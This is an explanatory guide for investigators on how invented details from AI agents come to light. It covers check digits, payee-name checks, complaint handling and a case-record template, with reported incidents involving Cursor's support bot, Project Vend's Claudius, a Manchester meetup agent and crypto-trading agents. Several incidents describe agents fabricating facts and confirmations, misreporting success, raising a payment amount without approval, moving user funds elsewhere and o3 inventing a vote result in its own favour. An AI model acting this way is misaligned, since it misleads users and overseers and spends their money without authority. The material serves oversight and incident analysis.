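# How invented details by AI agents were discovered in reported incidents

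## What an invented detail is and what to record about its discovery

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by operating software, such as by sending email, making payments or changing entries in a database. These tasks depend on details such as account numbers, addresses and dates, and sometimes the agent needs one that nobody gave it. It may stop and ask, or it may invent a plausible value and carry on. Because the invented value looks like the others in the file, the people who depend on the agent's work may see no reason to doubt it. How someone comes to suspect the value, and how they find out whether it was invented, matters to anyone who has to check an agent's work or judge an incident report about one.

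### Agents, tool calls, logs and memory

*Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues of agents with their own email accounts and file systems, uses "agent" to mean a model-powered entity that plans and acts towards a goal over several rounds. An agent acts through tool calls. Each call is a request to a piece of software with the values filled in; for a payment, these are the recipient, the account number and the amount. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), the agent may enter an incorrect value, leave one out or fabricate one, and then proceed as if the call were valid.

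A log is the stored, step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Memory is the notes the agent keeps and rereads later, because its full history does not fit into one prompt. The model chooses what goes into memory. A file called a log may actually be memory. In OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework that Shapira and colleagues used, the memory folder contains dated "daily logs", but the agent can edit them, so an investigator should treat them as memory and look elsewhere for an independent record.

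### What counts as an invented detail

An invented detail, or invention, is a specific fact that the agent presented as real without any source in its instructions, data or tool results. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, has a nearly identical category for IDs, names, timestamps or web addresses that the agent asserts as true without grounding in the user's input or the trace of the run.

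In a made-up example, the owner of a small furniture workshop tells an agent on Monday 2 March to pay a timber yard's invoice for £2,380. The agent looks up the yard in the supplier file, where the bank details field is empty. It enters a sort code and an eight-digit account number ending in 4471, both in the correct format, and adds the payment to Friday's run. The account number does not appear in any document the agent has read.

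An invented account number differs from an outdated fact or a miscalculation. If the file had held an account that the yard closed last year, the agent would have used an outdated fact, which has a source and can be fixed by correcting the file. If the agent had added up two genuine invoices and got the total wrong, it would have made a miscalculation, which anyone could check by finding the invoices and adding them again. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of model errors, makes a related distinction between output that contradicts established knowledge, including confused or misread facts, and fabrications that such knowledge can neither confirm nor refute. The account number is a fabrication in this sense, so only the yard, its bank or a document from one of them can show that it is false.

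A lie told on instruction also has a source, which is the instruction. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses "lying" only for falsehoods where the model knows the true answer and has an order or an incentive to say something else. An agent with a sales target might make up a flattering figure, which would be both a lie and an invention. *Telling FIBS* (2026) targets "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and concedes that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. Someone investigating an invented detail can leave that question open, because the test is whether the value has a source, and they can check that in a complete log.

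*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates fabrication, the production of false content, from omission, which includes failing to flag a gap in one's knowledge. The workshop's agent did both when it supplied a number without mentioning that the field was empty. A one-line warning would have prompted the owner to make a phone call.

A placeholder is a stand-in value, such as a row of zeros, that someone means to replace later. It becomes an invented detail once anyone takes it for real. An invented detail can also be correct by luck. For example, an email address guessed from a company's usual pattern may well reach the right person, in which case nobody complains and nothing fails. Only a source check, which looks for the instruction, document or tool result a value came from, will reveal that the address was a guess.

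### Made, used, noticed, confirmed

Four events involving the workshop's invented account number are worth timestamping. The agent *made* it on Monday 2 March at 09:04, when it typed the number into the supplier file. The workshop's bank *used* it on Friday 6 March at 16:00, when it sent the payment. On Thursday 12 March at 10:30, the yard's office manager *noticed* that the account on the payment notice was not the yard's and wrote to complain. The next day at 11:00, the workshop's bookkeeper *confirmed* that the detail was false by ringing the yard on the phone number in their signed contract and taking down the real account number, which was different.

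Undetected time runs from the first of these moments to the third:

undetected time = time noticed − time made

In the example, this interval is 10 days, 1 hour and 26 minutes. Counting from the payment would give less than six days and leave out the most useful part, the four days and seven hours when the false number was in the file and a check could have caught it before any money was paid. Counting up to confirmation would add a day that depends more on the bookkeeper's schedule than on how well hidden the invention was.

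Using an invented detail does not always produce an error message. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a manufacturing agent that queried a database with a plausible identifier it had invented. The query returned zero rows. The agent took this to mean that no failures were on record and wrote a confident summary reporting excellent quality. In a controlled test of the same kind of tool, with no restriction on what the model could enter, the model fabricated 43% of the identifier values across 72 calls. That rate describes one system and should not be generalized to others, but any software that accepts all well-formed values will also accept well-formed values that are invented.

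### How memory turns an invention into a fact

An agent that works for days has to summarise its own history. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes how this works in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, it summarises the file and continues from the summary. After enough rounds, the file keeps the agent's conclusions but loses the doubts attached to them. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, suspects that the same happens in the Village when an agent writes down a made-up value as a placeholder, and that after several summaries nothing marks the value as made up.

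Suppose the workshop's agent had written in its notes on Monday, "no bank details for timber yard, used 4471 for now". By Tuesday the note has been shortened to "timber yard: account 4471". On Wednesday the owner asks whether every supplier is ready for Friday's run, and the agent answers that the yard's details are on file. On Thursday it copies the number into a spreadsheet for the accountant. One empty field has led to a false entry, a false assurance to the owner and a false number in the accountant's spreadsheet. If the bookkeeper later corrects the supplier file but nobody corrects the note, April's invoice can be paid to the wrong account in the same way.

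Several experiments support parts of this chain. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave a hedged remark about a user's promotion to two commercial memory products, which extract "facts" from conversation and store them. Both rewrote the remark as a flat assertion in all ten trials, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Wording also affected how agents acted on a claim. When falsely told, without hedging, that a user was an administrator, all five models tested granted unauthorised access at a rate of 0.81. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0 and 0.40. Attributing the claim to an ordinary user made little or no difference for four of the five models. The scenarios were small and hand-built, and Kwon presents the rates as exact descriptions of them, not as estimates for agents in general. Still, the results suggest that dropping a qualifier such as "for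 now" can have serious consequences.

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) tested a widely used component that writes such summaries. They ran it three times on each of 90 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps, and traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and a tool output contradicted another three. The unsupported entries were mostly plans. Of the open to-do items, 67.7% had no source, compared with 3.4% of exact identifiers, and both figures are upper bounds. So the summariser seems to make up tasks far more often than account numbers. The greater danger with an account number is that the summary copies one the agent made up earlier.

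Routine memory maintenance won't remove the invented detail either. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, point out that a false fact is as relevant, novel and recent as the true one it displaces, so a memory system that ranks notes by those qualities cannot tell them apart. When *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted values in an agent's memory, 80% were still there at the end of the dialogue, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points where nothing else in memory bore on the question, and by 10 where other records or images still supported the right answer. The workshop's agent is in the first situation, since it has one note and nothing to check it against. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) adds that later tasks may combine stored facts into new conclusions, so some of the resulting false statements no longer contain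 the original invention. An accountant's total for "payments to verified suppliers" would be an example.

A model that has lost information sometimes reports the loss instead of inventing a replacement. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a Claude model after 2,000 pharmacology facts had been compressed into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. Asked about 20 of the facts, the model answered 40% correctly, reported the other 60% as lost and made up none. The test was small, and the model could answer "I don't know" to a question, which a payment form with a compulsory field may not allow.

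The source check can fail once the agent has saved an invented value. After the agent enters 4471 in the supplier file, the next lookup returns 4471 as a tool result, so the number seems to have a source. The investigator has to find where the number first appears in the log. If that is in the agent's own tool call, right after a lookup that returned nothing, the agent invented the number, even if many later records repeat it.

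### The case record

An investigator can put all this into one record for each made-up value and list every use of that value there. This is the simplest approach for invented details, although whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many is still an open problem, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

| Field | What to enter | The workshop's case |
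|---|---|---|
| Invention | The exact value, as it stands in the log | Sort code and account number ending in 4471 |
| Gap | The missing fact, and why it was missing | The yard's bank details; empty field in the supplier file |
| Reliance | Every person or system that acted on the value | Owner, bank, accountant |
| Discovery route | The channel through which someone first noticed | Complaint from the yard after a payment notice |
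| Confirmation | The independent source, and who consulted it | Bookkeeper's call to the number in the signed contract |
| Made | Time, marked known, estimated or unknown | 2 March, 09:04 (known) |
| Used | The same, for each use | 6 March, 16:00 (known) |
| Noticed | The same | 12 March, 10:30 (known) |
| Confirmed | The same | 13 March, 11:00 (known) |
| Still unknown | Open questions | Who owns account 4471; whether other notes contain it |

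The labels "known", "estimated" and "unknown" come from the incident report template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, which applies them to the start, detection and end dates. They keep readers from mistaking a guess for a known date. The gap deserves a proper entry because its possible causes need different fixes: the field may have been empty, a tool may have failed to respond, or a summary may have dropped a fact that the agent once had. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. A record compiled from published accounts will therefore have many unknowns to list in the last row, and readers should be suspicious if that row is empty.

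### Why the route and the confirmation need separate entries

The template from Sidhu and colleagues has a field for when someone detected the incident but none for how. Yet they cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Nobody could have calculated that figure without a record of how each case was detected.

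Merging the route and the confirmation makes the record of both inaccurate. A complaint raises a doubt but doesn't confirm an error, because the yard's office manager might have forgotten a second account. It is also a mistake to credit the check with the discovery. If the bookkeeper searched the log after the complaint and found no source for 4471, a report might state that "a log review identified the error". Readers would then conclude that log reviews catch such errors, even though nobody would have opened the log if the yard had not written.

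Confirmation also has to come from outside the agent's own output. The supplier file, the spreadsheet and the payment notice all show 4471, but their agreement confirms nothing because the number in all three came from the same tool call. Kwon found that a second source helped agents too. When the three models tested had a staff directory to check against, they granted no access wrongly. That directory was correct by design, however, whereas an investigator has to establish that the contract or the letterhead is correct before relying on it.

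Invented details are discovered in five ways. People who know the true value may complain or send a correction. A payment may fail, reach the wrong account or leave two sets of books that don't match. An email to a made-up address may bounce or go unanswered. Someone can also search the agent's records and logs for values that have no source. Finally, the agent may admit, unprompted or under questioning, that it made something up.

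## Using complaints and corrections from people who know better

Complaints take little effort to collect, since people send them unasked. They are also easy to misread, because someone can complain about an invented detail while believing it is real. In April 2025, the support bot of Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding program Cursor, told customers about a rule that the company later said did not exist. Customers protested that the rule was a bad one.

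### Cursor's one-device rule

A real fault in Cursor kept logging people out when they moved between computers. In *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a thread on the company's own forum, the first user to describe the problem thought it had begun about a week earlier. Another user, who went by BrokenToasterOven on Reddit, emailed customer support. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, he quickly received a reply signed "Sam" and did not know that Sam was not human. The reply, quoted by eWeek, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". According to Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, it also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

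In the week of 14 April, the story appeared on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Readers took Sam's email as official confirmation that Cursor had changed its policy, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed. About three hours after the Reddit post, according to dev.ua, the company replied that it had no such policy. Michael Truell, a cofounder, blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", apologised, and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that was causing the logouts. Cursor now labels support replies written by AI, according to eWeek.

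In the published accounts, customers objected to the rule but believed it was real, so they did not discover that it was invented. The forum has similar messages, including one from a user who called the policy "unnecessarily restrictive" and asked the Cursor team to reconsider. Those users may never have seen Sam's email, since another reply in the thread had told users not to run Cursor on several devices at once. On Reddit, the link to Sam is clear. A support team could have filed all these messages as requests for a looser rule and left the invented one in place. The invention was discovered only when the objections reached someone who knew the company's policy.

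The case record therefore needs separate times for the complaint and the discovery. The undetected time is longer than the three hours between them, because it starts when Sam first stated the rule. Nobody has published that time, but it may be well before BrokenToasterOven's email, since the New York Times, as quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, reported that the bot had told several customers about the rule. The database gives 19 April as the incident date, but that is the day Goldman's article appeared. The company had already denied the rule by then, so the date can't be used as the start of the undetected time.

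Sam claimed in its email that a one-device rule existed and that this rule explained the logouts. Customers could test the second claim themselves. One forum user compared versions of the program and found that 0.48.7 opened one session per login, while 0.48.9 opened more than ten and pushed out the earlier ones. Users also reported that two Cursor windows on a single computer could log each other out, which a one-device rule would not explain. These were users' own tests, but the results fit the company's statement that it was looking for a bug.

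The first claim is harder to settle. A reply in the *Auto logout* thread, written in the company's voice, told users that they could run Cursor on only one machine at a time, and blamed the logouts on unintended side effects of a recent change. In another thread, *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, a reply warned that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log one device out. Neither reply limits a subscription to one device, but both are close enough to Sam's rule to raise doubt about whether Sam invented it. Goldman presents the rule as entirely made up, but if Sam's documents included similar text, Sam misread a real rule. Only a record of what Sam had read would settle the question.

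### Objections from people with direct knowledge

Unlike the Cursor customers, who didn't know the company's policy, some people who object know the truth first-hand, so their complaint itself reveals the invented detail.

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler that Claudius emailed. On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. An Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed.

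Most readers of Claudius's messages would have had no reason to doubt that someone with a common first name worked at a partner company, but the employee could refute it from memory. Anthropic doesn't say what time the employee objected, but it places the exchanges that followed on the same night, so the invention probably lasted hours rather than days.

The correction was right, but Claudius responded irritably, rejecting it and threatening to look for "alternative options for restocking services". During the night it claimed to have signed the contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. In the morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a stream of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes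 then recorded a meeting with security that never happened, in which it was supposedly told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, so the employee's correction may not have caused the inventions that followed. But the episode does show that an agent's protest is not evidence that a well-informed objector is wrong. It also left a false explanation of the events in the agent's notes. An objector will achieve more by telling the people who run the agent, who can inspect and correct its notes, than by arguing with it.

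A correction sent only to the agent may go no further. Tekofsky reports that in the AI Village, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same model that ran the shop, claimed to have sent outreach emails and set up Instagram and Google landing pages for its online store. A fan of the project emailed the agent to point out that none of this had happened. Complaints were much less likely here because the agent had invented actions, and the people it claimed to have contacted were not expecting an email and so had nothing to complain about. The correction depended on an outsider taking an interest in what the agent had actually done. Tekofsky does not say how long the correction took to arrive or what the agent did with it.

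### The Manchester meetup

In spring 2026, an agent called Gaskell, which ran on OpenClaw, approached sponsors and journalists about a technology meetup in Manchester. The event's page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), describes the 1 April evening as "organised and co-ordinated entirely" by Gaskell. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* describes a team of seven agents with three humans overseeing them.

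The Guardian reported that Gaskell wrote to roughly two dozen potential sponsors and falsely implied that the newspaper would cover the event. A sponsor could not have judged this from the email, since a newspaper might well cover a party organised by a bot, but staff at the newspaper could have denied it at once. It is unclear whether a sponsor, a journalist or one of the three overseers noticed first. The Guardian published the story, but that doesn't prove it made the discovery, so an investigator should record how the claim was discovered as unknown.

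The discovery of another misleading claim is better documented. On Monday 23 March, Gaskell emailed a Semafor reporter offering an "exclusive". The reporter asked whether other journalists had received the same offer and learned that they had. Gaskell refused to name them, but its logs, which the reporter later obtained, contained the names and some of the correspondence. The reporter had no inside knowledge of the meetup but knew that an exclusive is offered to only one recipient, so a single question could test the claim.

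The same logs showed that another agent on the team had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval. The order was not an invented detail, but the loss of access shows that someone had found a problem and stepped in. Retellings of the Guardian's report attribute the order to Gaskell, whereas Semafor attributes it to a different agent. When several agents work together, the case record should name the agent that took each action, or the investigator may search the wrong log.

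### How long a company can take to acknowledge a complaint

Customers received false statements from chatbots before agents became common. In November 2022, while booking flights after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel.

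According to the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal issued on 14 February 2024, Moffatt applied for the partial refund on 17 November 2022. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. On 8 February, 83 days after the application but only three days after the screenshot, a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada still refused to pay, and the tribunal ordered compensation a year later.

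Like the Cursor customers, Moffatt at first believed the false statement and tried to use it. Air Canada's staff knew the real policy, so they could see that his refund claim was invalid, but they needed the chatbot's words to see that it was wrong. That is probably why they answered so quickly once they had the screenshot. The case is weaker evidence about invented details, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may not have been a language model, and its answer may have come from an old page or a badly written script.

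### Handling a complaint

A complaint may be the only sign that an agent has made something up, so whoever receives it should check the facts behind it before deciding whether to grant the request. These cases suggest the following procedure.

1. Save the agent's exact words, along with the time, the recipient and the message it was answering. Do this before correcting the agent, which may rewrite its notes. A public copy is not safe either, since moderators deleted the Reddit post about Sam.

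2. Turn the complaint into a factual question and put it to the person who owns the fact. "Please drop the one-device rule" becomes "Do we have a one-device rule?" The owner is whoever sets the rule or keeps the original record, and may not be the first colleague who answers. At Cursor, the forum replies and the denial on Reddit did not quite agree, so a careful investigator would also have asked for the written terms and for the limit set in the login system. It helps to ask for the true value without showing the suspect one. The bookkeeper in the workshop example asked the timber yard for its account number, which is safer than asking whether the number ends in 4471, because a busy person may just say yes.

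3. Look for the same statement in messages to other people. Searching for one phrase is not enough. "One device per subscription" and "expected behavior" have no words in common, yet both came from Sam's explanation of the logouts. A better search would pull up every reply the bot sent to a customer who mentioned being logged out. The agent's notes and any templates it has written for itself need the same search.

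4. Correct everyone who received the statement, including those who never complained. Cursor's denial appeared on Reddit, where a customer who had only read Sam's email might not have seen it. The correction should quote the false statement and give the true fact. It should also mention decisions that people may want to reverse, such as a cancelled subscription. The agent's notes and any database entries need correcting as well.

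A person, or at least a system that the agent doesn't control, should carry out the second and fourth steps. If Sam had received the question about the one-device rule, it might have confirmed the rule.

In the case record, the time in the "noticed" row depends on what the complainant believed. The Andon Labs employee said that Sarah did not exist, so the time of that objection goes in the row. When customers protest against a rule they think is real, their complaint is recorded as a separate event, and the "noticed" time is when someone first recognised that the rule was false. Without this distinction, a company could claim to have discovered an invented rule on the day of the first complaint, even if the complaint waited in a queue for a month.

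### When nobody objects

Complaints and corrections don't expose an invented detail if the people who receive it can't know the truth. The sponsors in Manchester couldn't, and neither could the customers whom Claudius told to pay into an account it had made up. Often the person who does know never sees the message. Tekofsky recounts that agents in the AI Village told other charities that Heifer International had endorsed their benefits tool. Heifer was best placed to contradict them, but it didn't receive the emails. If an agent's draft claims that a partner has agreed to something, someone can ask the partner to check that sentence before the email goes out, or send the partner a copy soon afterwards.

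Recipients may also have no reason to object, since people seldom question good news. A customer told about a generous refund has no reason to complain until the company refuses to pay, which may be months later, or never if the customer forgets to claim. If Sam had invented a looser rule than the real one, the Reddit thread might not have existed. Others have a grievance but leave without pursuing it. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a health-care start-up, told Goldman that she had stopped using Cursor's agent after an error that never cleared, because chasing a fix was too disruptive. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent's messages are accurate, and the number of complaints can't be used to estimate the number of inventions.

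The third weakness is that the complaint may go back to the agent that caused it. Warrick had contacted support about her error and received the same canned answer several times, which she thought an AI had probably written. The fan who corrected Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote to the agent's own inbox. The Cursor customers got past Sam by complaining in public, but customers were already cancelling by the time the company learned of the problem. A link to a person in each message would have given them another way to report the problem.

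Labelling AI replies, as Cursor now does, may help a little, because a reader who knows a bot wrote the email has a reason to check it. There is no published evidence of how many more invented details people have caught because of the labels. The labels also don't help a customer who doubts the answer but has nobody else to ask.

Another AI agent can also make the correction. When viewers of the AI Village asked for the result of a vote on whether o3, an OpenAI model, should stay on as leader, o3 made up a result in its own favour without looking at the votes. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had needed a fan to tell it that its own outreach had never happened, corrected o3 by checking the votes. It found that 9 of the 13 were against o3, as Tekofsky reports.

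## Catching invented payment details when money moves

Claudius, the shopkeeping agent that invented a colleague called Sarah, also told customers for a time to send payments to an account it had hallucinated. It took payments through Venmo, an American app in which people pay each other by username. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 report on the experiment, mentions the invented account in one sentence, without giving its name, how long the instruction stood, whether anyone paid, or who noticed. Perhaps a payment failed and somebody asked why, but that is an inference, and a payment can also succeed if the invented username happens to belong to someone.

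### What is known about Claudius's Venmo account

Published retellings fill the gap in three incompatible ways. PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices* calls the account non-existent, in which case no payment could have reached it. According to The Donut (2025), a newsletter, customers sent money to the wrong place, which would mean the account belonged to someone else. In *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article from February 2026, Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius itself made payments to the account and ran short of cash partly for that reason.

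Lewis-Kraus's version is hard to reconcile with the setup, because the tools Anthropic lists for Claudius include none for sending money. Anthropic wrote in a follow-up report that December, *Project Vend* (2025), that it still hadn't given the agent a payment interface, so that a human would check every purchase. But Lewis-Kraus visited the office while the shop was running, and he may have heard something Anthropic didn't publish.

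The gap may have arisen because the shop was not designed to take orders. Axel Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, which built the system, described that original design in *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast episode from Latent Space. People placed orders anyway, so Claudius got a Venmo account. The excerpt of Claudius's instructions that Anthropic published fits this history, since it has slots for the agent's name, email address and two street addresses, but none for a payment account. Perhaps nobody added the Venmo username to the instructions, or perhaps Claudius once had it and lost it from its notes.

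A customer who searched Venmo for the username and found nobody could have asked about it within minutes on Slack, the office chat system, but one whose payment went through had less reason to ask. Anthropic later gave Claudius a way to collect money before ordering, which suggests that in the first phase it often ordered before being paid. If so, the goods would have arrived as usual and only the shop would have lost money.

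Claudius, the agent managing the shop, was badly placed to notice a payment sent to the wrong account. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast episode from August 2025, Backlund said that the agent's "bank account" was a balance in Andon Labs' own database, which showed what people had paid by card. A Venmo payment to a stranger probably wouldn't have appeared there. One of the Latent Space hosts recalled a security camera for making sure that people paid, but a camera can't show whose account received the money. Someone at Andon Labs may have read the username in Slack and recognised that it was wrong. Backlund said that the team skimmed its logs and occasionally had a model go through them, and thought they were "probably missing some things".

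No known first-hand account settles the question. In the case record, the discovery route and all four times are unknown, and the last row should list, as an open question, whether any customer paid.

### Where the money goes

What a payment reveals depends mainly on whether the invented account exists.

| The invented recipient | What happens | Who learns of it first | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed, such as a number with a digit missing | The form or the payment software refuses it | Whoever entered it, possibly only the agent | Within seconds |
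| Well formed, but no such account exists | The payment fails or the money comes back | The payer | From seconds to a few working days |
| Well formed, and the account belongs to a stranger | The payment succeeds | Usually the person who was expecting the money | When they miss it |

The delay in the middle row depends on the payment system. An instant payment normally fails at once. With an ordinary electronic transfer in the United States, the receiving bank has two banking days to return money sent to an account it can't find, and under the rules for ordinary euro transfers it has three.

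How quickly a payment exposes an invented account number depends partly on whether somebody else happens to have that number. In the workshop example, account 4471 evidently existed, since the £2,380 didn't come back. If it hadn't existed, the bank would probably have rejected the payment on Friday 6 March. The same mistake would then have gone undetected for a little over four days instead of ten, and the workshop would have kept its money.

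Cryptocurrency removes even this chance of failure on many blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record such payments. A transfer to a correctly formatted address goes through whether or not anyone holds the key to it. If nobody does, the payer still sees a completed payment, and nobody can send the money back.

A payer can't count on a stranger to return a misdirected bank payment. Under UK and EU rules, a bank that paid the account number it received has normally carried out the payment correctly. It must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it need not refund it itself. According to *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), no one else currently has to repay a user whose agent loses money either. Lichtenberg reports on a proposed standard under which a neutral account would hold an agent provider's fee until someone had verified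 the work. For jobs that involve the user's own funds, the provider would post collateral, and an underwriter could promise to cover losses. This might also help uncover invented payment details, because a party that has to release a fee or pay a claim has a reason to find out where the money went.

### What check digits can catch

Many account numbers contain check digits, which are calculated from the other digits so that most typing errors cause a mismatch. Checking for a mismatch also catches some invented numbers.

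A US routing number, which identifies a bank, has nine digits. Call them d₁ to d₉. The number is valid only if this sum is a multiple of 10:

3(d₁ + d₄ + d₇) + 7(d₂ + d₅ + d₈) + (d₃ + d₆ + d₉)

For the routing number 123456789, the sum is 3 × 12 + 7 × 15 + 18 = 159, which is not a multiple of 10, so a payment form should refuse it. Changing the last digit to 0 lowers the sum to 150, which passes. For any first eight digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits works, so a random number passes about once in 10 tries. The test also checks only the routing number, which identifies the bank. Routing numbers are public, so an agent can easily find a genuine one, and there is no common test for the customer's account number that goes with it.

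An IBAN, the international account number that European banks use, has a stricter check. Suppose an agent invents the Belgian IBAN BE47 1234 5678 9002. The software moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, counting from A = 10, so B becomes 11 and E becomes 14. This gives 123456789002111447. A valid number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. This one leaves 16, so the software rejects it. It would pass with 32 in place of 47. Only one of the 97 possible remainders is valid, so a random IBAN passes about once in 97 tries. Some countries, including Belgium, build a further test into the account number itself, which makes a random number even less likely to pass.

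These odds hold for one random attempt. An agent that receives an error may try another number, and after seven random attempts it has a better than even chance of hitting a valid routing number (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). For an IBAN, it would need 67 attempts. A language model also doesn't choose digits at random. It may copy a sample number from documentation, which passes every time, or work out the check digits. Each refusal is therefore worth showing to a person, even if the agent's next attempt succeeds, because it may be the only visible sign that the agent was guessing.

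A Venmo username has no check digits, so any string of permitted characters is well formed. People are also likely to have taken the names that an agent would find plausible. An invented username may therefore be more likely than a random IBAN to belong to a stranger.

### Payee-name checks

A bank can also compare the name the payer entered with the name on the account. The UK's version is Confirmation of Payee, which the largest banks introduced in 2020 and most others have since joined. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, for euro transfers. Before the payer approves the payment, their bank sends the name and account number to the recipient's bank. Within seconds, the recipient's bank replies that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that it can't tell.

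Checking the name on the account catches an invented account number far more reliably than check digits do. A made-up number may well belong to someone, but the account holder will almost never have the same name as the timber yard. If the workshop's owner had run the name check as soon as the agent entered the number, the result would have been "no match", and the owner could have stopped the payment before any money left.

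The check only gives a warning, though, and the payer can usually go ahead. Many firms trade under a name that differs from the one on their bank account, so false alarms are common enough to make people careless. When an agent makes the payment, the warning may reach only the agent. In the EU, business customers can also opt out of the check for payments sent in batches, such as a weekly supplier run.

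A match shows that the name and account number belong together, but not that the payer owes the account holder money. The name check will pass if an agent invents a debt to a real firm and uses the firm's real account, or if the amount is wrong. Neither scheme covers Venmo, card payments or cryptocurrency. Venmo does show the payer a profile, but Claudius's customers may not have known what name to expect from a shop run by an AI.

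Some businesses send a new supplier a penny before the first real payment. This helps only if someone confirms with the supplier, independently of the agent, that the penny arrived, because a payment can go through without an error and still reach a stranger's account.

### The trade that went through

A payment can also reach the right place with an invented amount, as in a case described in Cobo's *Silent Override* (2026). Cobo sells cryptocurrency wallets and custody services, and the article recommends safeguards for agents that handle money, so this is a vendor's account of a problem in its own market. The article doesn't name the user or the agent and gives no transaction reference, so the story is hard for an outsider to check.

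On 26 March 2026, according to Cobo, a user told an agent to bet on a rise in the price of bitcoin through Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. At 11:49 the user told it to put up 0.1 SOL (Solana's currency) as margin, the deposit that covers possible losses. At 11:51 Drift refused the trade because the deposit was worth $8.32 and it required $8.52. The agent raised the margin to 0.2 SOL without asking, the trade went through, and the user saw the message "Transaction Successful". At 11:58 the user checked the wallet's balance on the blockchain and found 0.1 SOL less than expected.

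The agent sent the money to the correct recipient but invented the amount. The figure 0.2 appeared in nothing it had read. The user had specified 0.1, and at about $83.20 per SOL, Drift's requirement was 8.52 ÷ 83.20 ≈ 0.102. The case also differs from the workshop's because the agent replaced a value the user had supplied rather than filling an empty field, so it disobeyed instructions as much as it invented a detail.

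The discrepancy went undetected for about seven minutes. The blockchain showed the true balance as soon as the trade went through, but nothing alerted the user, who had seen a success message and had no reason to hurry. A user who checked the wallet once a week would have found it days later.

The failed payment in this case came before the invention. When Drift refused the payment at 11:51, a person could have decided whether to add 20 cents. But only the agent received the refusal, and it responded by making up a value that Drift would accept. Failed payments can be relied on to expose inventions only if the failures reach a person.

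Evidence that a payment was correct also has to come from the bank or the ledger, because an agent could make up a convincing receipt. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution about a shopkeeping agent that claimed to have placed an order when it hadn't. When Andon Labs asked for the order confirmation, the agent wrote one, emailed it to itself and forwarded it.

Cobo describes another case in which the agent did choose the recipient. A user asked an agent to buy tokens on Polymarket, a betting market. The agent wrongly concluded that the user's wallet couldn't sign the order, so it created a new address, moved the funds there and traded from it. It reported success, although the assets were now at an address the user didn't control. A format test would not have caught the error, since the address was real. Cobo doesn't explain how or when the user found out.

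Cobo recommends an independent gate that compares every payment, field by field, with what the user approved, and halts it if anything differs. Such a gate should have stopped both transactions. The workshop's owner had never approved an account number, so the gate would have had nothing to compare with the one in that payment. Catching it would take a further rule that halts any payment whose recipient a person hasn't approved. The gate couldn't have protected Claudius's customers, because they were making the payments themselves.

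### Payment links in the second phase of Project Vend

For the shop's second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for creating payment links. The stated reason was that Claudius could collect the money before ordering an item, which made it harder for customers to cheat the shop. Anthropic doesn't connect the tool with the invented Venmo account, but the tool gives Claudius much less opportunity to invent an account.

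Anthropic doesn't describe how the tool works. With a typical payment link, a person connects the shop's real account to a payment company's software once, during setup. For each sale, the agent enters an amount and a description, and the software returns a web address that contains a random code. The customer opens the page and pays. The agent never types the recipient, so it has no recipient field to fill with a guess.

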